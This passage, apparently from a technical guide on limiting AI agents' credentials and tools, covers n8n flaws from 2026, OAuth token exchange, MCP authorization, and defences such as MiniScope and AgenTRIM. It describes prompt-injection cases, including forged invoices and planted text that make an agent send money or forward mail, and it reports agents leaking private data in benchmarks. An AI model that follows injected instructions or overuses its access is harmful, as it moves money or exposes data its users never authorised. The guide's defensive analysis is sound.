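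GitLab's *CI/CD job token* describes a credential that a job can use only while it runs. The token has the same access level as the user who triggered the job, but it reaches fewer resources than that user's personal token. By default, it works in another project only if that project has put the job's project on its allowlist. The token is a careful version of running as the caller, but it has the same weakness as Elastic's comment trigger. If an agent changes a job's script and a senior developer then starts the job, the script runs with that developer's access level. GitLab (2025) has since added permissions for each kind of resource, such as packages or deployments. A token under these permissions can reach none of those resources until a maintainer grants access.

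GitHub states that any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it, and advises giving the credentials in workflows as few privileges as possible. Anyone who grants an agent permission to push code should therefore count everything those secrets give access to as part of the agent's authority. GitHub also lets developers set the permissions of each job's token. In its example, a job that opens an issue can read the code and write issues. For more sensitive credentials, GitHub offers secrets tied to an environment, such as the live version of a website. If the environment has required reviewers, a job cannot read its secrets until a reviewer approves the job.

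Kubernetes, a widely used container orchestrator, runs programs in units called pods and divides a cluster of machines into namespaces. Its access rules generally stop users from creating roles with more rights than they have themselves. But according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, permission to create pods in a namespace implicitly grants access to the secrets there, because a pod can load them. A pod can also run as any service account in the namespace, so a user who can create pods has, in Miller's terms, the authority of all those accounts, including their access to the cluster's API. The guidance recommends separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust, because it considers boundaries within a namespace weak.

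Some Kubernetes permissions allow more than their names suggest. Permission to list secrets also lets the holder read their contents. A "get" permission on one part of the interface to a machine sounds read-only, but it lets the holder run commands in every pod on that machine. The Kubernetes documentation warns that commands run this way also bypass the audit log.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, divides access more finely. A service account that runs a Datadog workflow needs permission to run workflows, permission to use connections in general, and access to each connection the workflow uses. Adding a payment connection to the engine therefore doesn't by itself let that account use it.

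### The n8n vulnerabilities of 2026

All these limits depend on the engine to enforce them. During 2026, security researchers and n8n disclosed a series of flaws in that enforcement.

The owner of an n8n credential can limit the web domains to which the engine may send its secret, so that other people can use the credential without stealing it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59207* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and NIST's *CVE-2026-59207 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, report that the AI Agents feature did not enforce this limit for MCP tools. A user with use-only access could therefore send the secret to an outside server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59207* (2026) adds that the flaw affected only installations where someone had switched on AI Agents and shared a domain-restricted credential with an ordinary member. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 2.27.4 and 2.28.1,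 and its own advisory is GHSA-h44j-f5r5-ph73.

Another flaw let users replace credentials. NIST's *CVE-2026-54305 Detail* explains that three parts of the Dynamic Credentials feature checked whether a user had logged in, but not whether the user had any right to the workflow or credential. A user could overwrite the tokens in a colleague's credential with tokens for their own account. The colleague's workflows would then run under the attacker's account and could send the company's data to it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54305* (2026) says the flaw affects only Enterprise installations that used the feature, and refers to n8n's advisory GHSA-2j5h-858j-5mpf. A month earlier, GitLab's *CVE-2026-45732* (2026) had described a similar flaw that let users with permission to read a shared credential replace its tokens.

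Pillar Security, an AI security research company, reported the most serious cases. *n8n Sandbox Escape* (Cohen, 2026) reports that any logged-in user could take control of the server and steal every stored credential, because the sandbox failed to keep code inside workflows away from the rest of the machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover*, n8n issued a patch, but a second flaw, found 24 hours later, bypassed it. Version 2.4.0 fixed both flaws in January 2026. The magazine gives both the maximum severity score of 10, while SecurityWeek's *Critical N8n Sandbox Escape Could Lead to Server Compromise* lists a score of 9.4 under the identifier CVE-2026-25049. Pillar advised users of affected versions to replace all their stored credentials, since these might have leaked.

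These were software bugs, and upgrading removes them. A problem comes from the design if it could still happen in an engine with no bugs. Such an engine would not send a secret to a forbidden domain or let a stranger overwrite a token, but it would still release a payment for an agent that had permission to write a workflow with the payment connection.

Even an engine without flaws must be able to read its own credentials, because it has to use them when nobody is there to type a password. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes how n8n protects its whole credential store with one encryption key. Anyone who obtains both the key and the database can read everything in the store. Keeping many credentials together increased how much each sandbox escape exposed, though it did not cause the escapes. If a server had held only one read-only connection, an escape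 would have exposed only that connection.

GitGuardian also searched public code for leaked n8n access tokens and found 4,576, associated with 1,255 host names. Of the 896 n8n installations it could reach, 321 accepted at least one of the tokens. Many of the tokens appeared to belong to owners or administrators. GitGuardian notes that such a token may be enough to abuse stored credentials even on a fully patched installation, because its owner may have the right to create workflows.

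GitGuardian counted 48 published vulnerabilities in n8n between January 2026 and the time of its research. The count does not show that n8n is less secure than its competitors, because GitGuardian did not compare them and a popular open-source product attracts more scrutiny. Reviewers can learn more from what the individual flaws have in common. GitLab's *GHSA-64xh-79j6-r5v8* (2026) describes several other AI features that also ignored the domain limits on credentials. Two further advisories from July, GitLab's *GHSA-cj9h-qx8g-pq2g* (2026) and *GHSA-6qc9-mqvw-jg7x* (2026), concern editors of shared workflows who could use credentials that nobody had granted them. In both cases, n8n checked access to credentials, but the check did not cover every way of referring to one.

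Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, that every access must be checked, applies to workflow engines. If each feature of an engine has to apply limits itself, a new feature may omit them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42226* (2026) describes a missing check in n8n, which did not verify that a caller was allowed to use a particular credential before using it to contact an address the caller had chosen.

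### What each limit costs

An agent that can edit workflows can undo most other limits on them, so editing rights are the first thing to remove. From version 2.47.0, n8n has a protected state that blocks every MCP tool not marked as read-only, with one exception for production runs, so the agent can start workflows that people have published but can't change them. People must then build the workflows themselves, although n8n promotes building them with coding agents. To keep this protection and still use coding agents, a company can let an agent build on a separate installation with no live connections and have a person move finished workflows across.

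The company can then offer each workflow as its own tool. n8n supports this with the MCP Server Trigger, a step that exposes tools from a single workflow. Someone has to write and maintain a workflow for every task, and the agent will be stuck when an unforeseen case comes up. n8n's general tool for starting workflows does not support workflows that pause for a person, so any approval a payment needs has to happen elsewhere, for instance in the payment system.

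Running as the caller has more practical obstacles. n8n's *End-user credentials* describes a feature that replaces the default fixed credential with the account of whoever triggers the workflow. It requires an Enterprise plan, works only with OAuth and certain triggers, and needs each user to connect an account first. n8n still labels it a preview and advises against relying on it in production. Mistral AI's *On-behalf-of workflows* describes a similar feature, in which the run exchanges its token for a short-lived one that represents the user. Mistral AI does not allow this for scheduled workflows, because nobody triggers them. Workato's *MCP Control Plane* applies the idea to MCP tools, so a request to Gmail or a sales database uses the calling user's permissions instead of a shared account's.

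Separate engines limit what a bug or a stolen token can reach. GitGuardian recommends treating each n8n installation as the credential store of one team or application. If marketing and finance have their own engines, an escape from the marketing engine's sandbox does not expose the payment credential. But the company has two servers to patch and monitor, and any workflow that spans both teams needs a connection in each engine. Forgetting to update one engine could cancel much of the benefit.

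Limiting where a connection may send its secret takes less work, since an administrator only has to keep a list of domains up to date. This protects against theft of the secret but does little about misuse. A payment connection that can contact only the payment system can still release a batch there. The flaws of July 2026 also make it unwise to rely on such a list as the only protection for a shared credential.

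### The invoice assistant with one workflow

The invoice assistant needs the engine for only one operation, so an administrator can replace run_workflow with a tool that starts a single workflow, "draft payment batch". The assistant can't edit that workflow or start any other.

This removes 95 of the 96 engine operations. It also removes the payee registration, because none of the remaining operations can create a supplier record, so the total falls from 100 to four. The reviewer should run the listing procedure again to confirm the new total. For example, if the payment system created a supplier record whenever a batch contained an unfamiliar name, the payee registration would have to go back on the list.

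The count stays at four whatever inputs the new tool accepts, so the reviewer has to check the inputs separately. If the tool takes a bank account number, a forged invoice could lead the assistant to draft a payment to a stranger. A safer tool takes an order number and an amount, and the payment system uses the account already registered for the order's supplier. The workflow can also refuse any amount above a fixed limit.

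The stored payment connection still permits eight operations, including releasing a batch, although the workflow uses only one. If someone with editing rights later adds a release step, the connection will allow it. A service account that can only draft batches would prevent that, if the payment system offers such a role. Using the account of the clerk who asked for the batch could make matters worse, because the clerk may also have permission to release it.

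## Choosing whose identity and credentials the agent uses

A service decides whether to carry out an agent's request by checking the identity behind its credential. For the invoice assistant, that identity could be the clerk who asked for the work, the assistant's own account, or a combination of the two that covers a single task. Microsoft observes that teams often don't decide this in advance and discover the gap during an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but nobody can say who authorised the action or under which role.

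### Acting as the user

In the simplest arrangement, the clerk signs in once and the runtime uses the clerk's token for every request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this impersonation. A service cannot tell the agent from the clerk within the rights the token carries.

Suppose the clerk can perform all eight operations in the payment system. The assistant needs only one, drafting a batch, but it also gets the other seven, including releasing a batch and refunding a payment. It can also read everything in the clerk's mailbox, which may hold salary letters and password resets as well as invoices. If a forged invoice misleads the assistant, the damage can extend to everything the clerk can access, and the payment system will record the assistant's actions under the clerk's name.

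However, this arrangement prevents the assistant from showing the clerk a record that the clerk has no right to open, and the company does not have to maintain a second set of permissions.

### Giving the agent its own account

The company could instead create a service account that can read invoice mail, look up orders, draft batches and reply to suppliers. The assistant then could not release a batch, no matter who asks. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. It warns against sharing one secret among several agents, because nobody can tell which agent acted, and revoking the secret is slow and incomplete.

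The weakness is that the account has the same access no matter who is using the assistant. Suppose a junior warehouse employee is allowed to see delivery dates but not prices. The assistant needs prices to check invoices, so its account can read whole orders. When the employee asks what the company pays for order 4471, the runtime sends the query with the assistant's token. The order system finds the token valid, and the assistant reports the price.

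The model leaked the prices by following a polite request, without any attack. The assistant is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Telling the model in its prompt to keep prices confidential might help, but the order system would still return the record. To prevent the leak reliably, software has to check the employee's rights before the query runs.

### Limiting each request three ways

Let U be the operations the user may perform, A those the agent may ever perform, and T those the current task needs. A request goes ahead only if it belongs to

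U ∩ A ∩ T,

the set of operations that all three have in common. In the table, the task is to process the invoice for order 4471, except in the last row, where the junior employee asks about the order's price.

| Request | User may (U) | Agent may (A) | Task needs (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a batch for this order's supplier, for the clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Release that batch, for the clerk | Yes | No | No | Refused |
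| Draft a batch for another supplier, for the clerk | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read the order's price, for the junior employee | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The assistant could make the first three requests with the clerk's credentials, and the first, third and fourth with only its own account.

T is the hardest of the three sets to obtain, because nobody has a list of what each task needs. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes that people write a template for each kind of task, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel". When a task starts, software intersects the template with the authority of both the agent and the person who started the task, then applies the data owner's rules. The agent can request less than the resulting access at any point in the task, but wider access requires a new task. Silverlock published the proposal for Cloudflare,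 which sells network security services, and it describes a design rather than a tested product.

The agent does not write T, because if it could declare what its task needs, text in a supplier's email could cause it to declare more than the task needs.

When a tool starts a workflow that runs on its owner's stored connection, the payment system receives no information about the clerk or the task. The intersection formula then limits who can start the workflow but not what the workflow does, so a reviewer still has to list its effects.

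Most of the work of running this system falls to people. If the company handles 200 invoices a day and each one requires tokens for mail, orders and payments, its login system can easily issue the 600 tokens needed. Writing templates is harder, because somebody has to notice that invoices sometimes cover two orders, and the assistant will stall on those invoices until the template allows for them. Older services may accept only a fixed key and be unable to distinguish between users or tasks, so the company has to put a program in front of them that can. Scheduled runs have no user present, so someone must decide in advance whose authority they use.

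The choice is harder still for agents that serve a whole team. In Silverlock's example, Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open, and then Bob asks about it. An answer that draws on that source leaks Alice's data. If the agent uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Saving an answer prepared for Alice and giving it to Bob later also leaks her data, even though no service receives a new request.

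Silverlock does not claim to solve this and knows of no widely deployed system that solves it. He cites CI-Work, a 2026 benchmark of simulated office work, in which agents violated privacy rules in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. A company can give each person a separate session with the agent, but the team then loses the shared context that made a team agent attractive.

### Whether agents should inherit their users' rights

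Some practitioners argue that agents should not inherit their users' permissions at all. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the data-access company Immuta, argues that agents deserve less trust than the people who use them. An agent may do its task in a way nobody anticipated when granting the user's permissions. It may also work for several employees with different permissions, or create another agent.

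Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, took a similar position at a conference in October 2026: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, 2026). He thought current models were not mature enough for this, but made an exception for organisations with strong risk management and well-separated networks.

The case for inheriting the calling user's permissions is implicit in products that can run with them, such as those of Workato and Mistral AI. Inheritance stops the junior employee from reading prices through an agent and reuses access rules that the company already maintains. It also puts the user's name in the service's log. Scott complains that a log entry for a service account does not show who authorised the access or why.

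Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "inherit." It can mean that the user's rights are an upper limit, so the agent never does anything for a user that the user could not do alone, or that they are a grant, so the agent may do everything the user can. The arguments for inheritance support the first meaning, while Scott and Rojas object to the second. The intersection satisfies both sides because U is the upper limit and A and T can narrow it further.

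People still disagree about whether the extra narrowing is worthwhile. If an agent searches documents its user can already open and has no way to send anything out, the user's own read access may be enough. The case for narrowing is much stronger for the invoice assistant, because it reads strangers' mail and prepares payments.

Even the upper limit is too strict for some tasks. A junior employee may reasonably ask whether an invoice matches its order without being allowed to see the price. Under a strict intersection of their permissions, the assistant cannot read the price either. A small program with its own access could compare the two documents and return only "yes" or "no". This would give the employee a new, very narrow permission, which someone should approve as such. The employee could also work out the price by repeatedly asking about made-up invoices, so the program should accept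 only invoices the company has received.

### Token exchange, field by field

To combine a user's identity with an agent's, a company can use token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, published as RFC 8693. A program sends one or two existing tokens to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and asks for a new one. The main fields of the request are these:

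| Field | What it carries | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| subject_token (required) | A token for the party on whose behalf the request is made | The clerk's token |
| actor_token (optional) | A token for the party that will act | The assistant's own token |
| audience (optional) | The name of the service that should accept the new token | The payment system |
| scope (optional) | The access wanted, in words that each service defines | Drafting batches |

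A resource field can give the service's address instead of its name. Other fields specify each token's type. If the server accepts the request, it returns the new token and usually its lifetime in seconds. It must also include the granted scope if that differs from the scope the program requested.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
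  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "scope": "batch:draft",
  "iat": 1800000000,
  "exp": 1800000900,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
}
```

Here "sub" names the clerk and "aud" names the only service that should accept the token. The issue and expiry times are 900 seconds apart, so the token lasts 15 minutes. The "act" claim (a claim is a statement inside a token) names the assistant as the party now acting for the clerk. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity. If the request has no actor token, the server can only issue a token for impersonation, which identifies only the clerk to the payment system. If the request includes an actor token, the server's policy still determines whether the new token names both parties.

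If the assistant passes work to another program, a further exchange can nest one "act" claim inside another to keep a history of who acted. Services must base access decisions only on the token's main claims and the current actor, though they may log the earlier actors. The "may_act" claim identifies in advance who may act for the user, so that the server can refuse anyone else.

None of this narrows the new token by itself. The standard lets the program request less access but leaves the decision to the authorization server's policy. A server can follow the standard and still issue a token with the clerk's full rights and the assistant's name in the "act" claim. That token records both U and A but does not limit access to their intersection. Either the authorization server or the payment system has to do that.

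An agent can also request more access than it needs by combining several services in one token request. Jones and colleagues explain that a request listing several scopes and several services is a request for every scope at every service. If the assistant requests "read" and "write" for mail, orders and payments in one token, it asks for six combinations, including writing to the order system. With three separate requests, one for each service, it can ask for only the scopes it needs at each.

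The clerk's original token normally stays valid after the exchange, so a runtime that keeps it still has the clerk's broad access. Cancelling the original does not necessarily cancel the new token, because the standard does not firmly link the two. If the authorization server does not check which program is requesting the exchange, a thief can exchange one stolen token for others.

### Limiting the amount, the supplier and the destination

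A scope such as "batch:draft" does not mention money. OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396, lets a program send structured details in a parameter called authorization_details. To draft a batch of up to 5,000 euros for one supplier, the assistant's runtime could send this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_batch",
    "actions": ["draft"],
    "supplier": "S-208",
    "maximum": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "5000.00" }
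  }
]
```

The standard requires a "type", which determines what the other fields mean, and defines some common fields such as "actions". The company would have to define the "payment_batch" type and its supplier and maximum fields. The payment system must then check each request against those fields, because the maximum has no effect unless the system enforces it.

The example also sets no limit on the number of batches. Ten drafts of 5,000 euros would each comply but add up to 50,000. To prevent this, the company could also limit the total, but the payment system would then have to track it.

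Audience restriction limits where a token works. RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, lets a program name the service it wants to contact when it asks for a token, and the authorization server can mark the token for that service alone. Suppose the assistant also uses an outside currency-conversion server whose dishonest operator copies the token it receives and tries it on the payment system. If the payment system checks the token's audience, it will refuse the token because it was issued for the currency server.

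An audience restriction doesn't limit which operations a token permits at its intended destination. If the assistant holds a token that permits releasing payments, it can release them even when only the payment system accepts that token.

### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol had no authorization rules when it launched in November 2024. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that the March 2025 version added an OAuth-based framework and the June 2025 version added the rule about naming the target service. Servers from the first year may still rely on assumptions that later versions abandoned. The latest version is dated July 28, 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives March 30, 2027 as the target date for the next one.

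Authorization remains optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), so a server can follow the protocol and still accept requests from anyone who can connect to it. The rules apply to servers reached over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A local server that communicates through its standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead. A remote deployment that does support authorization has to meet these requirements, among others:

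- The client, the program that connects the agent to a server, must name the target server whenever it requests a token. It must do so even if the authorization server does not support the feature.
- The server must check that each token was issued for it, and must reject all others.
- The client must send its token with every HTTP request.
- If the authorization server's reply identifies its issuer, the client must compare this with the issuer it expected. This stops a dishonest authorization server from collecting codes or tokens that an honest one issued.
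- The server must not pass the client's token on to another service.

The last rule bans token passthrough, such as an MCP server for order lookups forwarding the clerk's token to the order system. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. The order system's log may show a source other than the MCP server that sent the request. Clients can bypass the MCP server's limits, such as a cap on the number of requests, if the same token also works directly at the order system. And if the MCP server doesn't check tokens, someone with a stolen token can use the server to reach the data behind it.

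Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the MCP server to use a separate token issued by the order system's own authorization server. Token exchange is one way to get it. But the rule does not require the second token to represent the clerk. A server that checks the clerk's token and then queries the order system with an administrator's account still complies, and the junior clerk can read prices again. A reviewer should therefore ask which credential each MCP server uses to call the next system.

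When an MCP server connects to another company's service, an attacker may also be able to exploit a user's earlier consent. The server may use one fixed client ID there for all its users. After a user approves access once, the other company may set a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server, give an address they control for replies, and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the other company skips the consent page because of the cookie, and the attacker receives a code that can be exchanged for a token. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask the user to approve each client separately before it contacts the other company.

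The rules on scope can also let an agent's access grow. A client that lacks a permission can request a new token, and it is supposed to ask for the earlier scopes as well as the missing ones. This saves the user from approving the same access repeatedly, but over a long task the token accumulates every scope the agent has needed. Silverlock would let the client request extra scopes only within a ceiling the company set when the task began. MCP has no such ceiling for tasks and no policy for individual tools and their arguments, so the company has to supply both.

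Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the latest version and finds no fundamentally new concepts among them. Companies that already run OAuth can therefore use the systems they have, but MCP also inherits OAuth's assumption that a person will approve access in a browser. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge this dependence in *The New MCP Roadmap*. They want a standard way for servers to recognise agents that run without a person present, but have not yet defined it.

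### How long a token should last

A 90-day key is valid for 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. If a runtime accidentally writes its credential to a log file and someone steals the file a day later, the 15-minute token will have expired, but a new 90-day key will have 89 days left. GitGuardian found leaked n8n tokens that still worked, so this is a practical concern.

The 8,640-fold ratio measures how long a stolen credential stays useful. It doesn't measure how much safer a short token is, because an agent can release a payment batch in a second. Short lifetimes also don't stop a misled agent from using its own valid token to do harm during the task, even if the task takes only three minutes.

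A program that runs continuously for 90 days needs 8,640 15-minute tokens, and it usually gets them with a longer-lived secret. Anyone who steals that secret can request new tokens too. Short-lived tokens therefore help only if the company stores the secret more securely than the tokens, and if the authorization server stops renewing the tokens when the task ends. Microsoft suggests that an agent keep one stable identity with minimal access and receive extra permissions only for the duration of a specific job.

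A token can also be tied to a cryptographic key. With an OAuth extension called DPoP, the sender has to prove with each request that it holds the key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Silverlock notes that the proof covers the type of request and the address, but not the contents. The same form of proof therefore works for drafting 50 euros or 50,000 if both requests go to the same address. The runtime also signs any request the model makes unless another check blocks it.

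### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

The runtime in the order lookup kept its token away from the model but stored it permanently in its own configuration. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the lasting secrets and provides access for one task at a time. With a broker, the invoice assistant drafts a batch as follows:

1. The model asks for a draft payment for order 4471. Its request contains no credential.
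2. The runtime forwards the request to the broker with an identifier for the task.
3. The broker checks that the task is still open and permits drafting. It then obtains a short-lived token for the payment system.
4. The broker adds the token to the request and sends it.
5. The payment system replies, and the broker returns the result without the token.

Silverlock describes a variant for a finance agent that compares accounts every night. At the start of each run, the broker exchanges the agent's broad identity for a credential that covers only that run and lasts at most ten minutes. The credential works only with a key that the runtime holds and the model never receives.

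The broker protects against prompt injections meant to make the model reveal a secret. Dhamsania reports that OWASP ranks mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first among MCP risks, and that attackers can often use prompt injection to retrieve secrets from a model's memory. However, a broker does not stop a harmful payment that the task allows.

A broker is also less useful when secrets can reach the model another way. The assistant reads mail, and a colleague may have emailed a password. Local MCP servers take credentials from their environment, so an agent with a tool that runs commands under the same account may be able to print those credentials. The company should run command tools under a separate account, or in a sandbox that contains no credentials.

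A broker that stores many secrets carries the same risk as n8n's credential store. A company can reduce the risk by having the broker request short-lived tokens from each service instead of storing permanent keys. An attacker who controlled the broker could still request tokens, but only until the company revoked the broker's access.

### Unfinished work on agent identity

Token exchange dates from January 2020, and its "act" claim can already name an agent that acts for a person, but companies can use the claim in different ways. Existing standards do not represent delegation consistently across different kinds of token or specify how to classify the party that acts, so McGuinness (2026) proposes a common format in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. OAuth also has no shared rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors when several programs exchange tokens in turn, or for deciding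 how much of the chain each service may see. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) define six ways to handle these chains.

Both drafts are individual submissions to the IETF, which has not adopted them as standards. McGuinness's draft, from April 2026, was set to expire on November 1, and the June draft by Prasad and colleagues on December 17. A third draft, AAuth, comes from Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard. According to Silverlock, it had reached its ninth numbered revision by July 2026 and covers separate identities for individual agent instances, permissions for tools, and approvals that arrive later.

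In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to software and AI agents, and invited comments. It sets no requirements, so a company cannot yet cite it as a standard that its agents meet.

The missing rules matter most when a token crosses from one organisation to another. The invoice assistant's mail, order and payment services all belong to one company, which can decide what its tokens mean and configure each service to match. If the assistant also had to log in to a supplier's ordering system on the clerk's behalf, the two companies would first have to agree how that system should interpret the "act" claim and which of the clerk's rights it should recognise.

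## Cutting down the tools, and what can be left to the model's choice

A narrow token makes a service refuse requests outside the task. A company can also rebuild the tools so that the model can't make such requests. But if several of the remaining tools can do the same job, the model usually chooses among them, and it may choose one more powerful than it needs.

### Four ways to narrow a tool

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege has to apply at several levels, since the wish for a flexible agent tempts developers to hand over many tools and credentials at the start. For the tools of a single agent, a developer can narrow:

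- whether the runtime offers the tool, for the whole task or only for the current step
- which operation it performs, for example by replacing a mail tool that reads, sends and deletes with one that only reads
- which arguments it accepts, such as the recipient, the amount or the file path
- how much it returns to the model, for example six fields of a record instead of all of it.

Some developers already work this way. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risks in agentic products, found that they commonly defined each tool's purpose and scope so that the agent had fewer ambiguous options. Common agent frameworks help mainly with choosing which tools to offer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that their defaults confuse offering a tool with authorising its use. It audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent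 Toolkit, all of which control by default which tools an agent gets. A developer who offers send_mail through such a framework still has to limit who may receive the mail.

Tool-call arguments can also carry private data out of the company. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that intercepts tool calls and removes personal data the tool does not need. For instance, a restaurant booking needs a name and a time, but not the reason for the guest's hospital appointment. The evaluation used 90 scenarios and simulated four models with scripted changes to prepared calls, so it cannot measure how much real models overshare.

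### Two of the invoice assistant's tools, rewritten

The assistant's query_orders tool has so far taken an order number. A developer in a hurry might instead have let the model write its own SQL, the language used to query databases. One call could then return all million values in an orders table with 50,000 rows and 20 columns. The same login might give access to other tables, and if it allowed changes to the data, the model could change prices or delete orders.

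The safer version takes one number and runs a fixed query:

```sql
SELECT order_number, supplier_id, item, quantity, unit_price, status
FROM orders
WHERE order_number = ?
```

The database puts the number in place of the question mark and treats it only as a value, so text in that field cannot become part of the command. The tool returns six values, or nothing if the order does not exist. Its database login should be able to read only this table, because a bug in the tool could otherwise restore the old access.

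The model can still try one order number after another. The tool can prevent most of this by accepting only orders that belong to the supplier whose invoice started the task, and by allowing only a few lookups per invoice.

The mail tool changes more:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | send_mail | reply_to_supplier |
| The model supplies | Recipients, subject, text, attachments | Order number, text |
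| Software supplies | Nothing | The supplier's address and the subject line |

The new tool looks up the address in the company's supplier records. It should not take the address from the incoming message, because a forger can write anything there. An injected instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address now fails, because the tool has no field for an address and no way to attach a message.

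However, the recipient may be the attacker. A dishonest supplier could hide a request for a competitor's prices in an invoice, and the tool would send the answer to that supplier. Restricting lookups to the supplier's own orders and starting each invoice with an empty context both help keep competitors' prices out of the model's context. A stricter tool would let the model choose only among prepared replies, such as "invoice received" or "the amount differs from the order". The assistant could then leak very little, but a person would have to answer every unusual question.

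### Working out permissions from a plan

Rewriting tools by hand suits an agent that does the same job every day. It is harder to do for a general assistant connected to mail, calendars and shared files, because nobody knows what its next task will be. Several research systems therefore try to narrow access automatically.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use the OAuth scopes that services already define. Each scope covers a group of tools, and MiniScope treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. An agent starts with no permissions, and a request then goes as follows:

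1. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan.
3. If the user has not yet granted some of them, MiniScope asks.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted permissions, and forwards it with the user's credentials only if it passes.

The calculation is an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem in which each permission is either granted or not. In a simple version, let x be 1 for each scope the user grants and 0 for the others, and let c be the scope's cost. The program minimises

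Σ c·x

on the condition that at least one granted scope covers every tool in the plan. Suppose a mail service has a "read" scope covering two tools, a "send" scope covering one and a "full" scope covering ten, and that each scope costs as much as the number of its tools. A plan to read a message and answer it then costs 3 with the two narrow scopes and 10 with the full one.

There can be more than one smallest set of permissions, though. The invoice assistant could look up order 4471 with permission to read either this month's orders or this supplier's orders. Both are enough, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises this problem and notes that MiniScope uses its cost model to settle such cases without discussing whether the best answer is unique. So somebody has to decide whether a month of everyone's orders is more sensitive than years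 of one supplier's.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that language models had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When they had a language model choose the permissions instead, proprietary models were 70–83% optimal and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope's own method defines the optimum, so the comparison is better evidence that language models choose permissions poorly than that MiniScope chooses them well. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

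MiniScope relies on a plan from an untrusted model. If a hostile email leads the agent to plan to delete mail, MiniScope finds the smallest permission that allows it, and the deletion goes ahead unless the user refuses. A plan that leaves out a necessary step is less dangerous, but it means interrupting the user later with another question. Zhu and colleagues also state that MiniScope does not directly prevent extra calls within a granted scope. An assistant with permission to send mail can send it to anyone, so the developer still has to restrict the call's arguments.

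### Filtering the tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows the set of tools an agent can use while it works. Before deployment, it lists the tools found in the agent's code, prompts the agent to use each one, and checks the logs to confirm that the tool exists and find out what it does. In tests on 500 agent configurations, it missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. By default, it labels a tool high-risk if the tool makes lasting changes outside the agent, and low-risk if it only reads.

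At each step the model proposes some calls, and AgenTRIM decides which tools are available:

| The model proposes | Tools available at this step |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk tools | All low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk tools | The proposed tools and no others |
| A mixture | All low-risk tools, while the high-risk calls wait |

A separate language-model judge then has to approve each high-risk call. It works from a short summary of the task's progress and never sees the agent's reasoning. Another component writes the summary from the user's request, the calls so far and their results.

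Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary tasks while text planted in their data is meant to misdirect them. It has 97 tasks and 629 variants with injected instructions. In one variant, an attack in a file made the unprotected agent send money to the attacker. With AgenTRIM, the payment tool was unavailable and the attack failed. They report a low rate of successful attacks and high task performance, though tasks took about 1.85 times as long. The papers on two competing defences, CaMeL and AgentArmor, report that tasks took three to nine times as long.

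The second row of the table shows how much depends on the judge. If an injected instruction makes the model propose only send_money, the filter makes only send_money available. The judge is then the last check, and the summary it reads may reflect the attacker's text because tool results feed into that summary. The judge can also refuse a legitimate payment if it misreads the task. AgenTRIM records the refusal in the agent's context so that the agent does not keep trying.

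The default labels also leave every reading tool available during low-risk steps. For the invoice assistant, this would include any tool that can read the whole mailbox, even though a leaked password-reset email can do more damage than many actions that change data.

### Hiding a tool until the task has reached it

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose risk-aware causal gating, which shows the agent only the tools for its next step. Every tool needs a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. The software searches for a path of tools from the current facts to the goal and gives each path a score:

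score = number of steps + λ × total risk

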